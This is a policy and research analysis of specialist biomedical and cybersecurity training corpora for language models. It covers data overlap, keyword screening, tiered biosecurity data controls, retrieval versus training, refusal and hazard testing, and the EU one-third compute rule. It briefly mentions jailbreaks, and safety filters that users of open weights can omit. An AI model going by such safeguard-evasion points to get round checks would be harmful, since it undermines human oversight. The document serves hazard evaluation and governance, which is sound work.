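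Yet RedSage's web filter marked 89.8 billion tokens as security text, slightly more than the whole biomedical estimate. Security developers still report a shortage because a filter may count related pages that an expert would not, such as news about data breaches, advertisements for antivirus software and many copies of the same announcement. When Primus's developers removed duplicates from their own filtered pages, they lost 83% of the tokens. The 89.8 billion tokens are also only about 0.5% of the crawl they came from, so even a small error rate on the rest would add a lot of irrelevant text.

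Developers lack accurate, detailed writing about how security work is done. Much of it probably never reaches the web, because companies keep their incident reports and internal notes private. Medical researchers, by contrast, advance their careers by publishing their results.

### How large a corpus can add little

The biomedical collections in the table total 84 billion tokens, equal to 0.23% of the size of Qwen3's pretraining data. RedSage's filtered security pages equal 0.25%. The developer of a general-purpose model could include both without noticeably changing the mixture, and has good reason to, since users ask about medicine and computing. The two security teams took their web pages from FineWeb, which developers of general-purpose models can also use.

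If a specialist corpus has $N$ tokens and the parent model has already trained on a share $s$ of them, the amount of new text is

$$N_{\text{new}} = (1-s)\,N$$

A corpus the size of Meditron's (46.7 billion tokens) with 90% overlap would contain 4.7 billion new tokens, as many as a corpus a tenth of the size with no overlap. A corpus's advertised size is therefore a poor guide to how much new text it contains unless $s$ is known.

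A model may have processed a rare paper only once among trillions of tokens, and training on it again could help the model retain the facts. But repetition mostly strengthens what the model could already partly recall, which is consistent with the small gains in the medical retests.

For a fully open parent such as Apertus, researchers can measure the overlap directly by searching its training data for the documents in a medical corpus. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, they can only test for overlap indirectly.

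The simplest way to test whether the parent model has trained on a document is to give it the opening and check whether it continues with the exact words. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model trained on that text or a copy of it. Because models memorise only a small part of their training data, the lack of a match is weak evidence that the model did not train on the text.

Another test compares the parent's next-token loss $L$ on papers from before and after its training cut-off. A lower loss on the earlier papers suggests that the parent trained on them, but research topics and vocabulary also change over time, which could make the later papers harder for any model. A reference model that trained on neither group can correct for this. The evidence of overlap is then

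$$D = \left(L^{\text{parent}}_{\text{later}} - L^{\text{parent}}_{\text{earlier}}\right) - \left(L^{\text{ref}}_{\text{later}} - L^{\text{ref}}_{\text{earlier}}\right)$$

Suppose the parent's training data ends in 2024 and the reference model's in 2022, and a researcher compares papers from 2023 and 2025. If the parent's loss is 2.0 on the 2023 papers and 2.3 on the 2025 papers, while the reference model's losses are 2.5 and 2.6, then $D$ is $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$. A clearly positive $D$ suggests that the parent trained on the 2023 papers, but it doesn't show how many of them the parent trained on or whether the parent learned their contents.

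The loss during continued pretraining is weaker evidence. If it starts low and hardly falls, the text was probably familiar to the model, but a large fall may only mean that the model has learned the field's phrasing.

### Screening CORD-19

Overlap also limits what a developer can achieve by screening a specialist corpus for risky text, since the parent may have trained on the same text elsewhere. Screening also has a downside, which depends heavily on how strict it is. Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, measured part of this downside on CORD-19, a public collection of research papers on coronaviruses. They used three keyword lists: a short, precise one, a longer, human-curated one, and a comprehensive one that combined all the terms. A program scanned every text field of every record and redacted or removed content whenever it found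 a match.

Meng and Zhang also used the three lists to screen 30 harmful and 30 harmless chatbot prompts. The table gives both sets of results, with the prompt counts calculated from the published rates.

| Keyword list | CORD-19 records removed | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.46% | 13 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Curated | 20.87% | 18 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
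| Comprehensive | 70.40% | 22 of 30 | 13 of 30 |

The comprehensive list removed about 150 times as large a share of the collection as the short list. The study does not report how many of the removed papers were risky, but the prompt results suggest that the comprehensive list catches a lot of harmless text. It blocked four more harmful prompts and eleven more harmless ones than the curated list.

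The problem is likely to be worse for papers than for prompts, because a long document has many chances to match. Suppose that a harmless paper consists of 83 passages of 100 tokens, and each has a 1.5% chance of containing a listed term. If the passages are independent, the chance that the paper contains at least one match is

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^{83} \approx 0.71$$

Whether a keyword filter deletes whole papers or only the matching passages can matter as much as the choice of keywords. Deleting whole papers would discard 71% of them, while deleting only the matching passages would discard 1.5% of the text.

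Meng and Zhang did not train a model on the screened collection, so their removal rates measure how much text is lost to screening but not whether screening helps. O'Brien and colleagues did find a benefit, but they filtered the data used for the original pretraining. A developer who screens CORD-19 before using it to adapt Llama 3.1 does not remove what Llama 3.1 has already learned.

### Proposals to control new biological data

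*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling data before they become public. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels rank pathogen data by how much the data could help an AI model gain dangerous abilities. The levels would apply only to newly created data.

| Tier | Access |
|---|---|
| BDL-0, the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
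| BDL-1 | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Users prove their identity and credentials |
| BDL-3 | An overseer approves each use, which takes place in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Users also go through screening beforehand |

In a secure environment, researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Medical researchers already work this way with patient records in England's OpenSAFELY. Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, so nobody could release those models openly. An independent board would write the rules for all scientists, including those without government funding, and scientists could appeal its decisions.

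The proposal mainly concerns models trained on genetic sequences and laboratory measurements. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told Axios that ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude are not the concern (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). The proposal would not affect a team that continued a language model's pretraining on PubMed.

The first argument for controls is that nobody can recall data once they are on the open web. Some developers of biological models have left virus data out of training, and their models did worse on virus-related tasks. But anyone with the missing data can train an open-weight model on them. In October 2026, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reported that such filtering was effective and selective in protein models but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data could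 make open release safer, because a malicious user would lack the data needed to undo the filtering. Laboratory data also take money and expertise to produce, whereas computing power and code are widely available.

In a 2026 memo, EBRC, an American engineering-biology consortium, recommends tiered access to the US government's biological data as agencies connect their collections, because records that carry little risk separately can reveal more together.

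Axios reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, they endorsed a general call for data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. The shorter version of the framework in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), describes its restrictions as an expansion of that call.

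The main scientific objection to excluding risky data is that nobody can reliably identify it in advance. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) argues that researchers can't pick out data points whose removal would prevent a dangerous prediction but preserve a closely related useful one, such as whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which would hinder research. The report instead recommends that agencies fund more public biological data.

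AISI's finding that filtering was selective weakens this objection but doesn't refute it. A filter can spare unrelated biology and still damage useful work on the same viruses, which is the loss the National Academies describe. Bloomfield and colleagues call their tiers preliminary. They assume that a model needs data closely related to the ability in question, and acknowledge that they would have to revise the tiers if models can generalise from less specific data. Researchers could test this assumption by training copies of one model with and without each type of data.

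Open science also depends on speed. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, so Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines. They would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak, but *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic commentary from the University of Virginia, questions whether a panel could act in time. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using the early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the controls before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. The commentary asks for an exception to the tiers that works without lengthy deliberation, but doesn't reject them.

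Controls in one country would also achieve little if laboratories elsewhere published the same kind of data, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme needs international agreement to work in the long run. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still described the tiers as a proposal. Meanwhile, preprint publishers are making research easier for machines to use. *Preprints as research record* (Stein, 2026) sets out a plan by openRxiv, which runs bioRxiv and medRxiv, to link papers with their data, code and laboratory protocols in one open corpus.

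## Retrieval over specialist literature as an alternative to training

A model can use public papers and catalogues without training on them if a search system supplies the relevant passages when someone asks a question. In most comparisons, this retrieval adds more factual knowledge than ordinary continued pretraining. In a 2023 test on recent news, it raised Mistral 7B's score by 39 percentage points, compared with 2 for continued pretraining. However, training on heavily rewritten text can match retrieval, and the strongest models gain nothing from retrieval on standard medical questions. None of these studies measured hazard-relevant knowledge, but their results affect how evaluators should test for it.

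### How retrieval works

*A Survey on Retrieval And Structuring Augmented Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. To build the index, a program splits each document into short passages and runs them through an embedding model, which turns a passage into a list of numbers (a vector). Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a user asks a question $q$, the program computes a vector for it too and scores each passage $b$ by multiplying the two vectors:

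$$s(q,b) = \mathbf{v}_q \cdot \mathbf{v}_b$$

The program puts the highest-scoring passages in the prompt, and the language model generates an answer from that prompt. More elaborate systems let the model control when to search, or search again after processing the first results.

Retrieval has three advantages over training. The operator can update the system by adding documents, which matters a lot in security because new vulnerabilities appear daily, faster than anyone can retrain a model (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *CTIConnect*). Users can check an answer against the retrieved passages. Retrieval also avoids the cost of a training run, although each answer takes more computation because the model has more text to process.

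The quality of a retrieval-based answer depends on the quality of the search. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) notes that a model given the wrong passage will faithfully quote it. In an example from *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), a search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama 3.1 8B used some of them in its answer.

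Search also works poorly when two sources describe the same thing in different words. Security companies call one Russian hacking group APT29, Cozy Bear or Nobelium, and their reports rarely use the formal terms in catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK. Cheng and colleagues tested ten models on questions that required connecting such sources. Search methods designed for each kind of task clearly beat plain search, while general-purpose improvements closed at most 5% of the gap.

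Retrieval also depends on knowing what to search for. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, the model's initial hypothesis was that a child had a parvovirus infection, so it searched for material on parvovirus and never found the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. A specialist might have searched more widely. Retrieval doesn't settle which of two conflicting papers to believe, and it can't supply a practical skill that no document describes.

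### Facts newer than the model

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early case for retrieval in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (The MiST paper, whose first author is also called Ovadia, is a separate study.) They tested three models on 910 questions that GPT-4 had written from Wikipedia articles about events after the models' training ended. They either trained the models on the articles or let the models search them.

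Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, ran a similar test on events from 2024, with questions that require combining several facts. (This group, at the University of California, Irvine, is the third with a first author named Yang.) They also tried supervised fine-tuning on practice questions.

| Events | Model | No added knowledge | Continued pretraining | Fine-tuning on questions | Retrieval |
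|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | not tested | 87.5% |
| 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | not tested | 58.5% |
| 2023 | Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | not tested | 87.6% |
| 2024 | Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 81.3% | 65.4% |
| 2024 | Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 83.2% | 67.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 2 7B, instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 88.4% | 75.3% |

Retrieval scores 33 to 37 points higher than continued pretraining in every row, but both tests favour retrieval because the question writers worked from passages in the searchable collection. That collection therefore always contained the answer, whereas the medical literature may not.

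Fine-tuning scored highest on the 2024 events, but it had an even bigger advantage because its training questions were written from the same passages as the test questions. Although a different language model wrote each set, the fine-tuned models may have been trained on near-copies of the test questions.

The first study also covered five MMLU subjects, including anatomy, college biology and college chemistry. Across 30 comparisons, retrieval added an average of 6.1 points and continued pretraining added 1.5. The retrieval average is somewhat inflated because the published scores match the best of five settings for the number of passages retrieved. For Mistral on college biology, retrieval added 7.6 points at the best setting and 5.8 on average across the five.

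Continued pretraining worked better when the text stated each fact in several ways. With ten paraphrases of each passage, Mistral's score on the 2023 events rose to 58.8%, still far below its score with retrieval. MiST's developers later used the same idea to build their corpus.

### Training that catches up

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, took the idea much further with two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They trained each model on many rewritten versions of a document collection, mixed with questions and answers about it. They compared each trained model without retrieval to the original model with retrieval and to the trained model with retrieval.

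| Test | Questions | Model | Retrieval only | Training only | Both | 95% margin, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuaLITY, long stories | 4,609 | Llama | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% | ±1.9 |
| QuaLITY, long stories | 4,609 | Qwen | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% | ±1.9 |
| LongHealth, clinical documents | 400 | Llama | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% | ±6.3 |
| LongHealth, clinical documents | 400 | Qwen | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% | ±6.0 |
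| FinanceBench, company reports | 150 | Llama | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% | ±11.3 |
| FinanceBench, company reports | 150 | Qwen | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% | ±11.2 |

Han and colleagues report that training beat retrieval in five of six cases. Only one of those leads, Llama's 2.9 points on QuaLITY, exceeds its margin of error, so the two methods are best treated as roughly equal. The evidence for combining them is stronger. On the clinical documents, the trained models with retrieval scored 8.6 to 10.3 points higher than the original models with retrieval. A trained model can therefore be more useful than the original even to someone who already has a search tool.

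Han and colleagues estimate that Qwen3 8B would have to train on about 142 times as much rewritten text as there was in the original stories to match retrieval. If the same ratio held for the 67 billion tokens of downloadable papers in PubMed Central, the rewritten corpus would have about 9.5 trillion tokens, about a quarter of Qwen3's pretraining data. Training on rewritten text therefore looks practical for a small collection but not for a whole scientific literature.

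Retrieval seems to lose less of its value than continued pretraining does when the model has already trained on the same text. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew exactly which text each one had trained on. Searching a model's own training data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of searching new text. A model may be unable to recall a passage it trained on, and retrieval supplies the passage again. The tests covered general science and common sense, so the percentage could differ for specialist papers.

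### The same medical facts, trained or retrieved

Klila, Bannour Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, tried both methods with the same source of medical facts. They built a graph from the Unified Medical Language System, a US government resource that combines more than 200 medical vocabularies. The graph has 3.4 million concepts joined by 34.2 million relations, such as one condition causing another.

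To test training, the study turned the graph into about 100 million words of text and continued the pretraining of two older models, BERT and BioBERT, on it. Both are encoders, small models that learn by filling in hidden words and choose between labels instead of writing answers. BioBERT had already been trained on billions of words of biomedical text. To test retrieval, the study gave Llama 3 8B the part of the graph that best matched each question.

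| Method | Model | PubMedQA, 500 questions | BioASQ, 140 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | BERT | 50.7 → 53.0 (+2.3) | 66.6 → 71.6 (+5.0) |
| Continued pretraining | BioBERT | 52.8 → 54.2 (+1.4) | 79.7 → 75.6 (−4.1) |
| Retrieval from the graph | Llama 3 8B | 51.2 → 54.4 (+3.2) | 75.0 → 80.0 (+5.0) |
| Largest 95% margin, unpaired | | ±6.2 | ±10.8 |

No change exceeds its margin of error. Llama's 5-point gain on BioASQ is seven more correct answers. Continued pretraining changed every score by 2 points or less on four other tasks, which were tested only on the encoders.

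The models differ too much for the comparison to be clean, although Klila and colleagues argue that using a single source makes it so. Llama 3 8B is far larger than the encoders and has a different architecture. The encoders had also been fine-tuned on practice questions for each test, and Llama had not. A matched experiment would compare Llama after continued pretraining on the same 100 million words with the original Llama using the graph.

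Their main example also raises doubts about what the graph contributed. Asked whether the drug ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis, Llama answered no on its own and, correctly, yes with the graph. But the retrieved path showed only that the drug and the disease appear in the same terminology list, which is no evidence that the drug works. BioASQ has only two possible answers, so the graph may have raised the score partly by making Llama more likely to say yes.

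### Smaller gains for stronger models

Kim and colleagues had 18 medical experts check the passages that a typical medical retrieval system found for 200 questions. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. When GPT-4o used this system, the share of its answers that were factually correct fell from 68% to 62%.

The team then built a better system, which rewrites the question before searching and filters out irrelevant passages. They tested both systems on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and on 1,278 clinical cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. The table gives the change in points compared with the same model without retrieval.

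| Model | Benchmarks, typical system | Benchmarks, better system | Clinical cases, typical system | Clinical cases, better system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The better retrieval system raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by about four times the 1.6 points that Jeong and colleagues found for medical adaptation after fine-tuning, though the two studies used different tests and models. The system did not help GPT-5.4 or the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, the two models that scored highest without retrieval. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, followed the same pattern as general models of similar accuracy.

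Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain most of the knowledge these tests cover, so retrieved passages add little and irrelevant ones mislead. Recent or very specialised documents could still help, but standard benchmarks rarely cover them. In OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found that web browsing was a main source of the gains in biology but gave no meaningful help in cybersecurity.

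### MedHallu

Some studies give the model the right document directly, which shows how much retrieval could add if the search never failed. In *MedHallu*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked models to decide whether answers to 10,000 medical research questions were true or invented. They ran the test with and without the relevant research text in the prompt and scored it with F1.

The text raised the average score of four medical models from 0.522 to 0.660, a gain of 0.138. Med42 gained 0.381 and BioMistral gained 0.078, while OpenBioLLM lost 0.060. Nine general models gained an average of 0.235, calculated from their individual scores (the paper gives 0.251). The medical models' improved average is still low, since a model that labels every answer as invented would score 0.667 if half the answers are invented.

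One pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B and its medical version UltraMedical, comes close to allowing a comparison between an adapted model and its parent with retrieval.

| Model | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.522 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.1 8B UltraMedical | 0.619 | 0.773 |

The medical version leads by 0.097 without the text, but the general model leads by 0.024 when both have it. The general model with the text also far outscores the medical version without it. The published precision figures imply that the general model detected about 82% of the invented answers with the text, up from 39% without it. Its precision hardly changed, so it did not improve just by labelling more answers as invented.

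### Testing models with and without search

Most hazard tests measure what a model can answer from its weights alone, but a real user can add a search tool. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the parent's scores without and with search, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ the adapted model's scores. Testing the weights alone gives the effect of adaptation as $A_0 - P_0$. For a user who has search, the effect is

$$A_1 - P_1$$

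The effect of adaptation can be smaller or larger when models are also given the relevant text. In the MedHallu pair, it falls from 0.097 to −0.024 once both models have the text. In Han and colleagues' clinical results, by contrast, training added 8.6 to 10.3 points on top of retrieval.

If a general model with a literature search matches an adapted model, testing the weights alone understates what a user can obtain from the general model. It also overstates the adapted model's importance, since restricting that model would remove little capability. A low score from a model trained on filtered data is likewise only partly reassuring, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well once the prompt contained the missing facts.

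An evaluator could run each model three times: without documents, with a working search tool, and with the relevant passage already in the prompt. The third run estimates the most that perfect search could add, and the gap between the second and third scores shows how much depends on finding the right text. Because retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's scores, the evaluator should use the highest of the three scores to estimate what a user could obtain.

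WMDP's questions and answers are public, so a model with open web access might find the answer key. A fixed document collection or private questions would prevent this. The collection should also match what the assumed attacker could read, since many papers are behind paywalls.

O'Brien and colleagues' objection that people can search for themselves still applies when a model scores highly with access to search. The objection is weaker for people who can't judge or combine what they find, since a model may do that for them. To measure the model's contribution, evaluators need to compare people who have both the model and a search engine with people who have only the search engine. Amazon's study included a search-only group on its first day, but multiple-choice tests have no such group.

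## What developers checked before release, and the European rule on modified models

Most developers of adapted models have not checked whether their training raised hazard-relevant knowledge. Those who tested for misuse mostly measured how often the model refuses harmful requests. European rules do not require them to do more. The European Commission generally treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The main adapted models used between 0.01% and 2.3% of that amount.

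### What the developers stated and tested

BioMistral's developers say the model has no mechanism against harmful content, and RedSage's developers acknowledge an inherent risk of misuse. Such warnings don't measure the risk.

| Model | Parent | Hazard-relevant knowledge compared with the parent | Statement or test on misuse | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | Mistral 7B Instruct | No published test | No mechanism against harmful content | Public weights |
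| RedSage | Qwen3-8B-Base | 10,000 offensive-skills questions | Acknowledges a risk of misuse | Public weights |
| Foundation-Sec instruct | Llama 3.1 8B, through Foundation-Sec-8B | No test by Cisco | Refusal test with 400 requests | Public weights; Cisco advises adding a filter |
| MiST | Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-32B | No published test | Refusal test of the 8B versions | Staged or controlled release possible |
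| Fully Open Meditron | Five fully open models and Gemma 3 27B | No published test | Discusses clinical risks | Public weights, data and code |

Only RedSage's developers compared their model with its parent on questions about offensive security, and they wrote those questions to test what the model had learned from their documents, not to check for hazards. All five teams name the parent model, so outsiders can make the missing comparisons wherever the weights are public.

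According to Weerawardhena and colleagues, the instruct version of Foundation-Sec had no dedicated safety training beyond basic instruction-tuning and no training against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. It refused or safely answered 92% of the 400 HarmBench requests, close to the 95.0% that Cisco later reported. Adding LlamaGuard, a separate model that filters requests and answers, raised the rate to 99%. Cisco recommends using such a filter, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

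Kassianik and colleagues also defend Cisco's release of the original base model, arguing that commercial providers' restrictions hinder security professionals, while serious attackers can already train their own private models. This is reasonable for well-funded attackers, but it doesn't cover people who couldn't train a model themselves, who would gain most from a free download.

MiST's developers measured refusals before and after adaptation. They used a part of CyberSecEval that asks for help with known attack techniques, and a language model judged the responses. Qwen3-8B responded safely 75.8% of the time, compared with 89.8% for MiST 8B after fine-tuning and 85.3% for the final version. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that specialisation did not weaken safe behaviour on this test. They add that the result does not establish safety against attackers who adapt their prompts, spread a request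 over several turns or give the model tools. A refusal rate also does not measure whether the model learned anything useful to an attacker.

Ovadia and colleagues are also the only team in the table to propose limits on access. They plan to have testers probe the models for harmful uses before release, and they may release "higher-risk artifacts" in stages or to approved users "when warranted". They don't specify which test results would justify this, and staged release limits access only until the weights become public.

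Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues did test Fully Open Meditron for safety, but in the clinical sense. In one test, a language model compares two answers to a patient case and chooses the safer one. The judging model's agreement with clinicians on safety was only 0.311, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clinicians agreed with each other about as little (0.306), so even patient safety is hard to score consistently. The team lists confident errors, inherited biases and overreliance by clinicians as risks, and warns that the models are not intended for clinical use.

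### The one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, but it does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the modification causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) as the original model.

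A modifier may not know the original figure and may be unable to estimate it. In that case, a fixed threshold applies instead:

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | One third of $10^{25}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Any other general-purpose model | One third of $10^{23}$ operations, or about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ |

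"Systemic risk" is the Act's category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in it if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can also designate models.

The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August.

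The European rule on modified models seems not to have changed in 2026. An EU law, the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July, but the summary in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to this rule. Mayer Brown gives two conflicting 2026 dates for the Commission's guidelines, although the thresholds it describes match the 2025 text. In May 2026, the Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still showed only the version of 18 July 2025.

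### Working out the ratio

For ordinary large language models, the guidelines give an approximate formula for training compute:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. If a modification leaves the number of parameters unchanged, most of the formula cancels:

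$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \frac{6 \times P \times D_{\text{new}}}{6 \times P \times D_{\text{old}}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}}$$

The ratio is therefore the number of new tokens divided by the number of old ones. Each pass over the same text counts separately. The table includes MiST's two passes over its mid-training corpus and one over its fine-tuning data. The other rows cover a single pass of continued pretraining.

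| Model | Parent's training tokens | Added tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron | 2 trillion | 46.7 billion | 2.3% |
| RedSage | 36 trillion | 12.6 billion | 0.035% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | about 15 trillion | 5.1 billion | 0.034% |
| Primus | about 15 trillion | 2.8 billion | 0.018% |
| MiST 8B | 36 trillion | 3.5 billion | 0.010% |

Even Meditron would have needed about 14 times as much training to reach the one-third threshold. Uncertainty about the inputs doesn't change the result, because both models are so far below the threshold. Using all 48.1 billion tokens that Meditron's developers collected gives 2.4%, and Cisco's later figure of 8 billion tokens for Foundation-Sec-8B gives 0.05%.

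BioMistral shows how the fallback works, because Mistral has not published the number of tokens used to train its parent. One pass over BioMistral's corpus took roughly

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{9}) \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

which is about 0.4% of the $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ threshold.

Training on specialist text alone could hardly reach the limit with a modern parent model. A third of Qwen3's training data is 12 trillion tokens, about 140 times the estimated 84 billion tokens of biomedical text that anyone can download in bulk. The Commission expects that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

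### What crossing the threshold would require

Crossing the threshold would not by itself mean that the developer of a small adapted model had to test for hazards, because the Act requires evaluations of dangerous capabilities only for models with systemic risk. By the formula, training Llama 3.1 8B took about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than a tenth of the $10^{25}$ at which the Act presumes systemic risk. A third more compute would still leave the total far below that level.

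The developer would instead have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the added training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duty, but not from the other two. The summary could still help with hazard assessment, since outsiders would learn more about the corpus.

The duties are much heavier if the parent model has systemic risk. A modifier who crosses the threshold must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification changes the risk. This implies that the original provider should consider smaller modifications in its own assessment, much as OpenAI did when it trained gpt-oss further before releasing it. But a parent like Llama 3.1 8B falls below the systemic-risk level, so these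 rules don't require its original provider or a company that adapts it to run a hazard test.

### Compute or capability?

The Commission justifies using compute mainly on practical grounds. General-purpose models vary too much for anyone to list precisely which capabilities should count, and many companies need a condition they can check easily. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, and the guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. Unlike a test score, the estimate doesn't depend on the prompt format or scoring method.

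The relative threshold also treats small and large models alike. Training on a given corpus takes about ten times as much compute for a 70-billion-parameter model as for a 7-billion-parameter one. Someone modifying a large model would therefore exceed a fixed limit before someone adding the same text to a small one.

But the Commission also calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and the adapted models show no sign that a higher ratio of continued pretraining to the parent's training goes with a larger gain. Meditron's ratio was nearly 70 times Foundation-Sec-8B's, yet most of Meditron's scores changed by only a few points, while Foundation-Sec-8B gained 9 points on root-cause mapping. MiST has the lowest ratio in the table and gained an average of 13.8 points on security tests. These gains come from different tests, so their sizes aren't directly comparable.

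Fine-tuning on completed security tasks raised OpenAegis's score on reproducing software flaws by 28.5 points. A compute threshold would probably miss even a gain that large, because fine-tuning usually uses a tiny amount of data compared with pretraining. This is the main argument for testing the change in capability directly.

None of this shows that the one-third rule has exempted a dangerous model. A capability test might have exempted the same models, because most of the measured gains were on defensive or clinical tasks. But the test would have given regulators evidence about hazards, which a token count can't provide.

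The guidelines leave some room for such evidence. The compute figure is only indicative, the underlying question is whether capabilities or risks changed significantly, and the Commission expects to assess individual cases. It is also considering other criteria, including benchmarks for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. But if regulators changed only the trigger, more small developers would have to publish data summaries, and still none would have to test for hazards unless regulators changed the duties as well.

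They would also have to choose which model to compare the modified one with. A rule that used the parent model would cover specialist versions of old models that have less hazard-relevant knowledge than newer general ones, while a rule that used the best available open model could miss a series of small increases in that knowledge.

### Can small developers run hazard tests?

A capability rule may be impractical because many adapted models come from university groups and small companies. MiST's developers, for example, ran all their experiments on one machine with eight processors. Few such teams employ biosecurity specialists, and none could easily run a study as large as Amazon's. They would also need SecureBio's help to use its private tests. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluation is still a developing field and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

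The objection is much weaker for public multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, which anyone can use for free. If each of WMDP's 3,668 questions takes about 200 tokens, testing both Foundation-Sec-8B and its parent model would take roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute that Cisco used for continued pretraining.

Interpreting the result is harder than running the test. Suppose that a rule required further checks whenever an adapted model's score rose by more than the 95% margin in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If the training had changed nothing, each part would still have a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. Treating the three parts as independent, the chance of at least one is

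$$1 - 0.975^3 \approx 7\%$$

so about one harmless model in 14 would face extra scrutiny. The test would also miss real but small increases, especially in chemistry.

Regulators could reduce the burden by splitting the work. Developers would run the public test on the parent and the adapted model under identical conditions, and a specialist evaluator would examine only the adapted models that scored clearly higher than their parents. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test general open-weight models, but they may lack the capacity to examine many small ones as well. Both steps would have to happen before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights.
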